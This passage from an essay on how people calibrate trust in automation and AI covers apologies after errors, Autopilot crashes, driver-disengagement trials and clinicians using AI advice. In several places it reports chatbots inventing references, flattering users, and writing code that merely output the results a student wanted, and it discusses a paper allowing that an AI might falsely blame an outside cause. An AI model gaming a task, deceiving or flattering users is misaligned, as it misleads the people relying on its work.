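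This seems to contradict the shopping experiment, in which people preferred the assistant that accepted the blame. Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* suggests a reason. In their investment game, 193 people received stock-market advice from an AI agent that seemed either human-like or machine-like. Mahmood and colleagues report that the human-like agent did better when it accepted full responsibility, while the machine-like one did better when it partly blamed an outside cause. People may assume that a machine's abilities are fixed, so a fault in the machine itself will recur, but expect a person who admits a fault to improve. Reich and colleagues found the same assumption among consumers who avoided algorithms after an error.

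Esterwood and Robert also paired the four repair strategies with more and less human-like robots in an earlier experiment with 164 people. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, Robert concludes that how well a strategy works can depend on how human the robot appears. But human-likeness may not be the whole explanation, because blaming the engineering team sounds more like an excuse than pointing to missing data does. The shopping experiment measured opinions of the assistants, not reliance on their advice.

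According to OwnYourAI's summary, the *AI & Society* paper allows that falsely blaming an outside cause may sometimes be permissible, for instance to keep users of a navigation aid calm in danger. This could harm calibration. If the aid reports that a lost signal caused a wrong turn when the real cause was an outdated map, the driver will follow the same map at the next junction.

### Whether a human manner protects a system

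Designers can make a system seem human by having it apologize, or by giving it a name, a conversational style, or a face that nods. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, found in two experiments that a conversational agent's errors reduced users' satisfaction less when the agent seemed human. They reason that because people make mistakes, minor errors by a human-like agent seem normal, and users make less effort to find the cause.

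Brendel and colleagues therefore consider a human-like design especially important for agents that are more likely to make errors, such as those based on large language models. This makes sense for keeping customers satisfied, but users learn which requests to avoid by looking for the cause of an error, and they most need to do this with systems that err often.

An experiment with a physical robot produced less favourable results for human-likeness. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe their study in *Science Robotics*, in which 50 young men talked and made decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pressed illogical suggestions on them. It gestured, made eye contact and nodded with some participants but stayed motionless with others.

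Pepper's errors lowered participants' trust in the robot and its influence on their decisions, whether or not it was expressive. When the robot was expressive, its errors also increased activity in two regions at the front of the brain, one that registers broken expectations and one that people use to work out others' intentions. The two regions began to work together more closely, which predicted a rise in oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in social bonding. The higher a participant's oxytocin during these errors, the less he trusted the robot and the less often he took its advice. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treat an expressive robot's error as a social violation and a motionless robot's error as a malfunction. Their article's title overstates the results, which concern how people process an error and do not show that expressiveness made trust fall faster.

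The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Human-likeness protected satisfaction in one but did not prevent a loss of trust in the other, the Pepper experiment, which had only 50 participants and could also have missed a modest benefit. Their explanations still conflict, since Brendel and colleagues describe users thinking less about a human-like agent's errors, while Ayaz and colleagues describe them thinking harder about those errors.

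The type of error is probably the main reason. People readily excuse a person for a small slip, but resent someone who interrupts them or insists on a bad idea. If they judge a human-like system by the same standards, they should excuse its small slips too, but resent it when it is rude.

Having a body is a less likely explanation. Mahmood and colleagues cite a study in which people judged conversational failures to be more severe when they came from a smart speaker than from a human-like robot. The outcome measured probably matters too, because a customer can be satisfied with a pleasant agent and still double-check its answer. Research on robots shows a similar divide between liking and perceived competence. Mahmood and colleagues cite one study in which people liked robots that made mistakes better than faultless ones, and others in which people considered such robots less competent and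 reliable. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary both manner and type of error in the same system, and measure both satisfaction and reliance.

### More anger at people, less reliance on machines

Apologies between people work partly by calming anger, but AI errors may provoke less anger. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) compared 250 people's reactions to minor and severe errors by a human or an AI. The human's errors provoked stronger negative emotions at both levels of severity. This difference appeared among participants who saw AI as having less capacity to feel than humans (called "experience" in research on mind perception), and it shrank when they credited AI with more of that capacity.

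In the *AI & Society* experiments, by contrast, an error reduced reliance more when the adviser was an AI. Both results can be true, since people may be angry with someone who should have known better and still expect that person to be right next time. With an AI, they may feel little anger but conclude that it can't do the task. This would help explain why a simple apology did little for the AI. It addressed resentment that users would hardly have felt, and gave them no new reason to expect a correct answer.

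If the results of Qin and colleagues carry over to AI systems designed to seem more capable of feeling, users could react to these systems' errors more as they do to a person's. The systems would then need to apologize to soothe anger that their design had helped cause. The brain and hormone measurements from the Pepper experiment are consistent with this, although neither study tested it directly.

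### Excusing a chatbot as one would a colleague

Users can also forgive a system that has done nothing to earn forgiveness. In *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction* (2025), Holtzman and Nimrod define this forgiveness as a shift from negative to positive feelings that lets users keep using the technology without resentment. In focus groups with 27 young adults, they identified four ways people forgive: weighing the error's consequences against the technology's benefits, shifting responsibility to its makers or themselves, talking to the technology or about it, and accepting that it has faults.

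Weighing costs and benefits is the most useful of these for calibration, because users need some idea of how often the technology fails. One participant could move on from an error that happened once a year, but would find it harder if it happened every week. Blaming oneself is fair after an ambiguous request, as with the voice assistants, but it can also hide a real weakness in the technology. Talking about an error may relieve frustration without helping users predict the next one.

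Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, apply the idea of forgiveness to language models. They interviewed 36 graduate student workers at an American university, all but one of whom used the models. Nearly all had encountered content that a model had made up, and many described pressure to keep using the models anyway. Viana and colleagues treat forgiveness as one way users justify this, by excusing a failure as an acceptable, human-like mistake. They take their definition of forgiveness from Holtzman and Nimrod, but describe a change in users' opinions, whereas the original describes a change in feelings. The difference matters because users can stop resenting a chatbot without thinking it is any more accurate.

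Twenty of the students switched between treating the model as a tool and treating it as something like a person. One called it "just a mathematical framework" and said they could not trust its words, but also thanked it and tried to be kind to it. Viana and colleagues suggest that seeing the model as a person makes its failures easier to forgive. They argue that this, combined with the effort users put into working around the model's faults and the model's tendency to flatter them, may deepen over-reliance.

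The interviews offer little evidence of that last step. Twenty-eight students raised over-reliance as a risk, but their accounts cannot show how often they accepted wrong answers. The students' reported habits suggest considerable caution. Thirty-one checked the model's output against other sources, and 22 had stopped using it for particular tasks. One stopped asking it for research papers after it kept inventing them. Another began using the model only as a last resort after discovering that it had written a function that simply produced the results the student wanted. These students forgave the model in the sense that they kept using it, but they relied on it less than before.

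### What users can learn from an apology

An apology improves calibration if it helps users predict the next error. Suppose someone has just caught a chatbot inventing a reference and will make 100 more requests. Eighty are general questions, which the chatbot answers with 95% accuracy, and 20 are requests for references, which it answers with 40% accuracy. It will make four errors on the questions and 12 on the references. If checking an answer always reveals an error, the number of errors the user misses depends on which answers the apology leads them to check.

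| After the apology, the user | Answers checked | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| feels reassured and checks nothing | 0 | 16 |
| learns that references are unreliable and checks those | 20 | 4 |
| remains suspicious and checks everything | 100 | 0 |

If errors are serious, reassurance alone leaves this user worse off than suspicion would. Telling the user what the weakness is prevents three quarters of the errors with a fifth of the checking.

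The apologies in these experiments vary widely by this standard. Users could learn what to check from those that mentioned sound-alike words or time zones. When the robot explained that it had not fully closed its gripper, people learned what had gone wrong, but not when it might happen again. The explanation that a chatbot does not verify its responses applies to everything it writes, so it gives users a reason for general caution but doesn't help them decide which answers to check first. Expressions of sympathy contain no information about future errors, and a false excuse leads users to doubt the wrong thing.

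Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling students why an aid might err can raise their trust too far, even when the explanation is true. The experiments on apologies measure outcomes such as liking, satisfaction, trust and overall reliance, so they cannot show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

In the experiments, researchers wrote the explanations and knew what had gone wrong. A chatbot in everyday use generates the explanation of its error in much the same way as it generated the error, so the explanation may be wrong too. It also usually apologizes only after the user objects. Alice received an apology because she had looked up the reference, and a user who had not would have received none and kept trusting the chatbot.

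## A guide robot and a driver-assistance system that people followed after seeing them fail

Most of the experiments on apologies asked people for their opinion of a system. When a machine leads people through a building or drives their car, researchers can also observe whether people follow it and where they keep their hands. People who have seen a machine fail, and even complained about it, may keep relying on it about as much as before.

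### A robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot's directions in a simulated fire. The robot first led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. Then a fire alarm went off and the researchers released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

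Thirteen people are too few to show that the earlier failure made no difference. If it had led one person in five to refuse, all 13 people in a group this size would still follow about one time in 18. The result does rule out a large effect, because if half of such people were inclined to refuse, all 13 would follow only about one time in 8,000.

TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports 42 volunteers in total, most of them college students, which leaves 16 for smaller trials of other failures. Some people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to stop people following it was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it the wrong way, in some cases toward a dark room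 blocked by furniture.

A robot that struggles to find a conference room may also struggle to find an exit, since both tasks require navigation. Participants may have assumed that an emergency robot would work well in an emergency even if it did other tasks badly. Checking is also riskier in a fire, because someone who stops to look for another way out loses time they may need.

The researchers also suggested simpler explanations. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The students may also have trusted technology more than other people do. Politeness and a sense of duty could make people follow a robot they didn't trust, but they can hardly be the whole explanation. Both would have applied just as much when the robot erred during the alarm, yet some people stopped following it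 then.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, measured trust and compliance separately. Participants met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and made several unusual requests. The faults significantly lowered participants' ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to have much influence on whether they complied. Compliance depended more on the kind of request, for instance whether its effects could be undone.

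These participants seem to have considered the stakes but largely ignored the robot's record. A well-calibrated user would consider both, and be especially wary when a faulty robot asks for something irreversible. But participants could also have reasoned that the researchers would not let their robot ask for anything harmful. If so, they were trusting the researchers, and the robot's faults would have mattered little to their decision.

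The same objection applies to the staged fire, and larger samples would not remove it. In other experiments, errors sometimes reduced trust in the robot and sometimes made it seem more human. A stronger test needs a setting without an experimenter, where people bear the consequences of relying on the machine.

### The Mountain View crash

*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs a commuter's drive to work in detail. On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving a Tesla Model X along US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

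At one junction, an exit lane split off to the left. A gore, a widening triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, separated it from the main lanes and ended at a concrete barrier. The car's data log covers the last ten seconds.

| Time before impact | Distance | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | – | Followed another car at 64 to 66 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Steered left toward the gore, with no hands detected on the wheel |
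| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | Inside the gore with no car ahead, began to accelerate from 62 mph toward the set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 | 0 | Hit the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph |

The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, because Tesla had not designed them to detect a crash cushion. Investigators could not establish exactly why the car steered left. The line on the right side of the gore had faded, and Tesla's engineers thought Autopilot had probably lost track of the lane for a moment or detected a stronger line on the left. The board attributed the steering error to limitations of the software that processes the camera images.

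The driver's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered the car toward this gore many times before. Four days before the crash, he wrote to the friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators examined 15 days of data from his morning commutes and found two similar incidents, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time the car steered left, apparently near the gore, and the driver steered it back within two seconds. The system detected his hands on the wheel both times.

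He had therefore noticed the error, worked out where it happened and told someone about it. Lee and See would call this high specificity, since he tied his doubts to a particular place. Yet on 23 March he was relying on Autopilot at that place without watching what it did.

The board concluded that he was most likely distracted by a game on his phone. A strategy game was the frontmost application when the car crashed, and in the last 11.5 minutes the phone used data at a rate typical of online play. According to the phone's logs, the game was also active between 9 and 10 a.m. every day that week, while he was on his way to work with Autopilot on, including 19 March, when he had to steer away from the gore. The board could not tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone when the car crashed, and his wife said that he never played while driving.

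If he was absorbed in the game, he could have crashed without having changed his mind about Autopilot. Knowing where a system fails helps a driver only if he notices that he has reached that place. He didn't need to watch the road to warn his friend, but he did need to watch it to act on the same knowledge at 65 mph.

### What the car could tell about its driver

Autopilot judged whether the driver was paying attention by sensing whether he was turning the wheel slightly. During the last 19 minutes, it displayed two visual alerts for hands-off driving, one of which progressed to an audible warning. It gave none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. In the final minute it detected no hands on the wheel for 43% of the time. (A light touch may not register, so his hands may have been on the wheel for some of this.)

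On this type of road, at that speed and behind another car, the system gave its first alert only after three minutes without detecting the driver's hands. The car reached the barrier 5.9 seconds after it began to steer left, so the wait for an alert was about 30 times as long as the time the driver had to prevent the crash.

The board found that the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of system limitations and the driver failed to respond. It attributed his failure to respond to distraction, likely from the game, and to over-reliance on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive. He would most likely have survived if the crash cushion had been working, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not yet replaced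 it.

The board called steering-wheel sensing an ineffective substitute for measuring attention, because drivers can keep a hand on the wheel while looking away from the road. It recommended that US regulators and SAE International, an engineering standards body, develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and that regulators then require systems that meet them. After an earlier fatal crash, it had asked six carmakers to monitor attention more effectively, and only Tesla had not officially responded.

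### How a corrected error can teach the wrong lesson

The board observed, based on earlier research, that people tend to become complacent when a system works reliably for long periods. It did not say that the earlier swerves had made the driver complacent. One possible inference from the incidents on 27 February and 19 March is that errors a driver corrects easily can also make inattention seem safe.

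A swerve that the driver corrects within two seconds does no damage. The driver may conclude from it that Autopilot makes mistakes, but also that these mistakes are manageable. The second conclusion holds only while the driver is watching the road. The driver has seen how safe Autopilot is with an attentive human, and can infer little from that about what happens when the human looks away.

Looking away also rarely has consequences. Suppose a system makes a dangerous steering error once in 100 trips, and the driver is looking away 30% of the time. If the errors and the lapses are independent, they coincide on 3 trips in 1,000. A commuter who makes 40 trips in four weeks has an 89% chance (0.997⁴⁰) of avoiding such a coincidence in that time. The chance of at least one reaches 50% after about 230 trips, or 23 weeks.

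Meanwhile, the driver corrects 70% of the errors, and the other 30% occur while the driver is looking away. Each correction and each uneventful lapse makes looking away again seem safer. If the driver starts looking away 60% of the time, the danger doubles, but most months will still pass without an error during a lapse.

Laboratory participants usually learned after every task whether the aid had been right, and their trust recovered slowly after an error. Drivers get no such feedback on their own attention, because a trip on which they looked at a phone for ten minutes usually ends the same way as one on which they watched the road throughout. They can adjust their view of Autopilot after each swerve they see and still not learn from experience how dangerous their lapses are.

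This also helps explain how drivers can trust a system less and still rely on it as much. A driver may believe that Autopilot is bad at a certain junction and still find it comfortable and useful on the rest of the road. Switching it off for the whole trip would mean giving up that comfort, and switching it off just before the junction requires the driver to remember. The driver could also keep it on and stay alert, but people are poor at monitoring automation for long stretches, as the board noted.

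### Drivers over four weeks of use

One fatal crash cannot show how drivers usually behave. Drivers also use phones in cars without automation. A survey cited by the board estimated that 9.7% of US drivers were using a phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018. To find out whether automation adds to distraction, researchers need to observe the same drivers with and without it.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* reports a study in which ten volunteers were given a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, ran the study with colleagues. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. Instruments recorded how often the drivers handled electronic devices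 or took both hands off the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were at first about as attentive with Pilot Assist or adaptive cruise control as when driving manually. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

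The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quotes a larger figure from Reagan. Once used to the lane centring, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. People seldom let go of the wheel when steering themselves, so this ratio starts from a low base. The doubling over the month is better evidence that experience changed their behaviour, because it compares the same people using the same system at different times.

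A second trial, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, tested this result with 29 more drivers, in two groups of ten and one of nine, over four weeks each. In the last two weeks, participants were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but the change over time differed between groups. CarExpert reports that two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, one of which had improved lane centring. The third group had updated attention reminders.

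Drivers in the third group were about equally likely to do other things in both halves of the month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, they were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. Weeks of error-free driving therefore cannot explain all the inattention. Some people may have trusted the car from the start, or used the chance to do something else. Reagan could not say whether the software changes caused the differences between groups, and with ten people or fewer in each group, a few unusual drivers could have produced them.

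In another experiment, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. Many quickly learned to predict its attention reminders, since the car gave them constant feedback about the timing. It gave them much less feedback about whether they were watching the road well enough. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argues that drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if a system teaches them that this is what paying attention means.

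Drivers' willingness to step in also seems to depend on how the system responds. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a study in which drivers accustomed to automation that switches off when they try to share the steering were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems allow some manual steering. Making small corrections may therefore help keep drivers engaged when the design makes it easy, though it can also make errors seem harmless.

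The four-week trials measured distraction and hands-off driving, not crashes, so they cannot show whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. It could in principle, if it prevented more errors than the added distraction caused. The trials do show that drivers gave up some of the supervision the systems depend on.

### Tesla's reply, and the Florida verdict

Tesla holds that drivers are responsible for staying attentive. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that after the Mountain View crash, the company maintained that the crash could only have happened if the driver was not paying attention. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and drivers got a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over each time they switched the system on.

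Tesla is probably right that an attentive driver would have prevented the crash, since this driver had corrected the same kind of error twice. The dispute is over whether a carmaker can rely on drivers' attention when it tends to fade as they use the product. The NTSB thought it could not, writing that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to stay attentive and to know where Autopilot was safe to use, when it was foreseeable that they would misuse it.

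Tesla improved the software after the crash and shortened the time before an alert. But when the board published its report, a car travelling at 90 mph would still cover a quarter of a mile before the system first alerted a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Regulators had found that most crash situations leave a driver less than three seconds to react.

A Florida jury considered a similar question. In April 2019, George McGee drove an Autopilot-equipped Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending to look for a phone he had dropped (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*, 2025).

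About $43 million of the $243 million verdict was compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, as the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out in support of Tesla. But the jury also decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped enable driver inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The victims' lawyers also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla replied that its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

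In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the case as pending.

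To the extent that it survives the appeal, the verdict settles responsibility for one crash, but it is weak evidence about how drivers in general come to over-rely on automation. Not every crash of a car with Autopilot involves over-reliance. In a fatal crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

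### Regulators and Full Self-Driving

US regulators are now examining Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also requires the driver's attention. In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded an investigation it had opened in October 2024 to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* notes that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and follows reports of nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counts it as one of three investigations of the system under way at the time.

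Investigators want to know whether the system detects when sun glare, fog or similar conditions have impaired its cameras, and whether it alerts the driver in time. An attentive driver can often see fog and take over without an alert, but a driver who has grown used to looking away depends on it. If the alert comes late or not at all, this driver has no sign in time that the trip differs from earlier ones when nothing went wrong.

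Some drivers may also have formed their expectations before they used the system. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting Full Self-Driving with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. The office warned that such claims may shape how drivers use the system. That is plausible, given that one of the Volvo groups was already highly distracted in its first two weeks, but the trials did not measure what those drivers had heard or believed about the car beforehand. Even an accurate figure for crashes per mile could mislead drivers if it was measured with humans supervising the system, because a low rate would partly reflect their attention and could encourage drivers to supervise less closely.

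## Users who know the subject: doctors, quiz experts and reviewers of AI output

The driver in Mountain View knew where Autopilot went wrong, but that knowledge could help him only if he was watching the road. A radiologist reading a scan is already looking at the evidence and can often judge it without advice. Many such experts are harder to mislead than the lay people in most experiments, but experience protects them less than one might expect, and some avoid wrong advice mainly by rejecting nearly all advice.

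### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

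| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced group scored about 26 percentage points higher than the least experienced. Even so, the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Its members had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Based on the rates in the table, the three groups got about 62%, 64% and 71% of all 40 mammograms right, from least to most experienced. Someone who knew nothing about mammograms would have scored 70% by accepting every suggestion.

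Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the drop could have come from harder images. But harder images alone would not explain why inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high significantly more than the other groups did. The size of the drop may not carry over to hospitals. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the AI system was simulated, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably soon lose its users' trust.

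In a smaller experiment with a real product, false alarms had no measurable effect on the most experienced radiologists. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The three inexperienced radiologists were certain that these places were clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 both with and without it.

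The kind of error may explain why these experts did better than those in the mammography experiment. Most of the false alarms marked harmless loops or funnel-shaped widenings in normal arteries, which a specialist in brain imaging will have seen many times. A BI-RADS category is more a matter of degree, so a wrong one can look reasonable. But each group had only three readers, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

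The software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found every aneurysm with it and 69% without it, so telling them to ignore it would have been poor advice. But they lacked the ability to dismiss its false alarms. Expertise does not remove every reason for following the software. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up its findings even when they doubted them, because of possible legal consequences.

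### Doctors given flawed advice

Language models can present a wrong diagnosis with a convincing argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how 44 doctors in Pakistan dealt with this. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

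Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, because a doctor who spotted every inserted error would still have had to solve three cases without help, while doctors in the other group had good advice on all six. The study would have needed a third group without AI to measure how much the errors misled doctors.

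A larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating based on the judgement of three other language models and shown with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. A simple warning evidently helped even doctors who had medical knowledge and training in AI.

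Intensive care specialists coped better with poor advice in the largest of these experiments. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible combination. The AI system had done better than the treating doctors in a test on the records of 6,928 patients, but it tended to do worse on complex cases like these.

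Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions without AI and in 56.3% when they saw the system's recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. The poor advice therefore did not make their choices worse and may have improved them.

Physicians who saw the system's recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it. This increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they also seemed to choose a neighbouring treatment more often, for example one with slightly more fluid (38.8% against 25.5%, *p* = 0.09). These neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further from the recommendation. The usual measures of reliance would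 miss this because they record only whether a person accepts or rejects advice.

A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven participants mentioned anything like this, so it is only a possible explanation. Other forms of advice worked less well. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time when they saw two or three options to consider, and 42.9% of the time when they saw options to avoid.

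The sepsis specialists probably had an advantage because the cases were in their own speciality. Doctors know many other areas of medicine only moderately well. In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, only about 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected a fictitious AI tool's wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion. Those who knew some dermatology did better.

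### Experts who reject good advice

Dermatologists judging skin lesions can rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI system's advice, and decided again. They kept a correct first answer 85.6% of the time when the advice was wrong, but switched from a wrong first answer only 10% of the time when the advice was right. The advice improved their accuracy by just one percentage point.

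In the disagreements that mattered, the dermatologists accepted 14% of the harmful advice and 10% of the helpful advice, so they showed no sign of telling one from the other. Theproportion of harmful advice they rejected and the proportion of helpful advice they accepted add up to 0.96, about what one would expect from someone who follows advice regardless of its quality. Across all cases, however, they relied slightly more on correct advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the system less, which protects them from its errors but also means they benefit less from its help.

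The more senior doctors in a study of ear diseases also rejected more of the AI's advice but were no better at choosing which to reject. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 26 of the 76 cases where they disagreed with it (34%), and senior residents in 30 of 187 (16%). The professors' final diagnosis was correct in 11 of their 26 rejections (42%), and the residents' in 14 of 30 (47%).

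It is easy to see how a good doctor could make this mistake. Suppose a doctor is right with probability *h* and a system with probability *a*, the question has two possible answers, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the doctor is

$$\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + (1-h)a}.$$

If a doctor is right 80% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right in 0.08/0.26, or 31%, of their disagreements. The doctor can reasonably feel competent and still be wrong in most disagreements, because these are a selected group of cases. To overrule the system, the doctor needs a reason that applies to the particular patient, such as a feature of the image that the system often misreads, and not just general confidence in their own skill.

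### Quiz teams that answered first

Expert quiz players came much closer to using advice well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, competed with help from 16 AI systems. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers, explanations and confidence scores of two AI teammates, and then settled on a final answer. The questions were hard for both people and machines, but often for different reasons.

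The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the better of their two AI teammates' answers would have scored 77.6%. Teams missed correct AI help in 3.9% of opportunities, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right.

The players' willingness to admit when they didn't know an answer contributed to these results. In about half of the decisions, they had no answer or were not confident in the one they had. In those cases, they adopted an AI teammate's answer 96.3% of the time. Quiz players get a lot of practice at judging whether they know something, because they lose points for answering early and getting it wrong. Doctors who have to write down a diagnosis for every image may find it harder to tell whether they know the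 answer or are guessing.

The teams did much worse when an AI teammate agreed with their mistake. If one AI repeated a team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The teams may also have been following a sensible policy of going with the majority, which here was the team and one AI. The 64.5% figure leaves out all the times when the majority was right. But agreement is weaker evidence when the sources tend to make the same mistakes, and the players had little way of knowing whether theirs did. When both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one gave it up more than 10% of the time.

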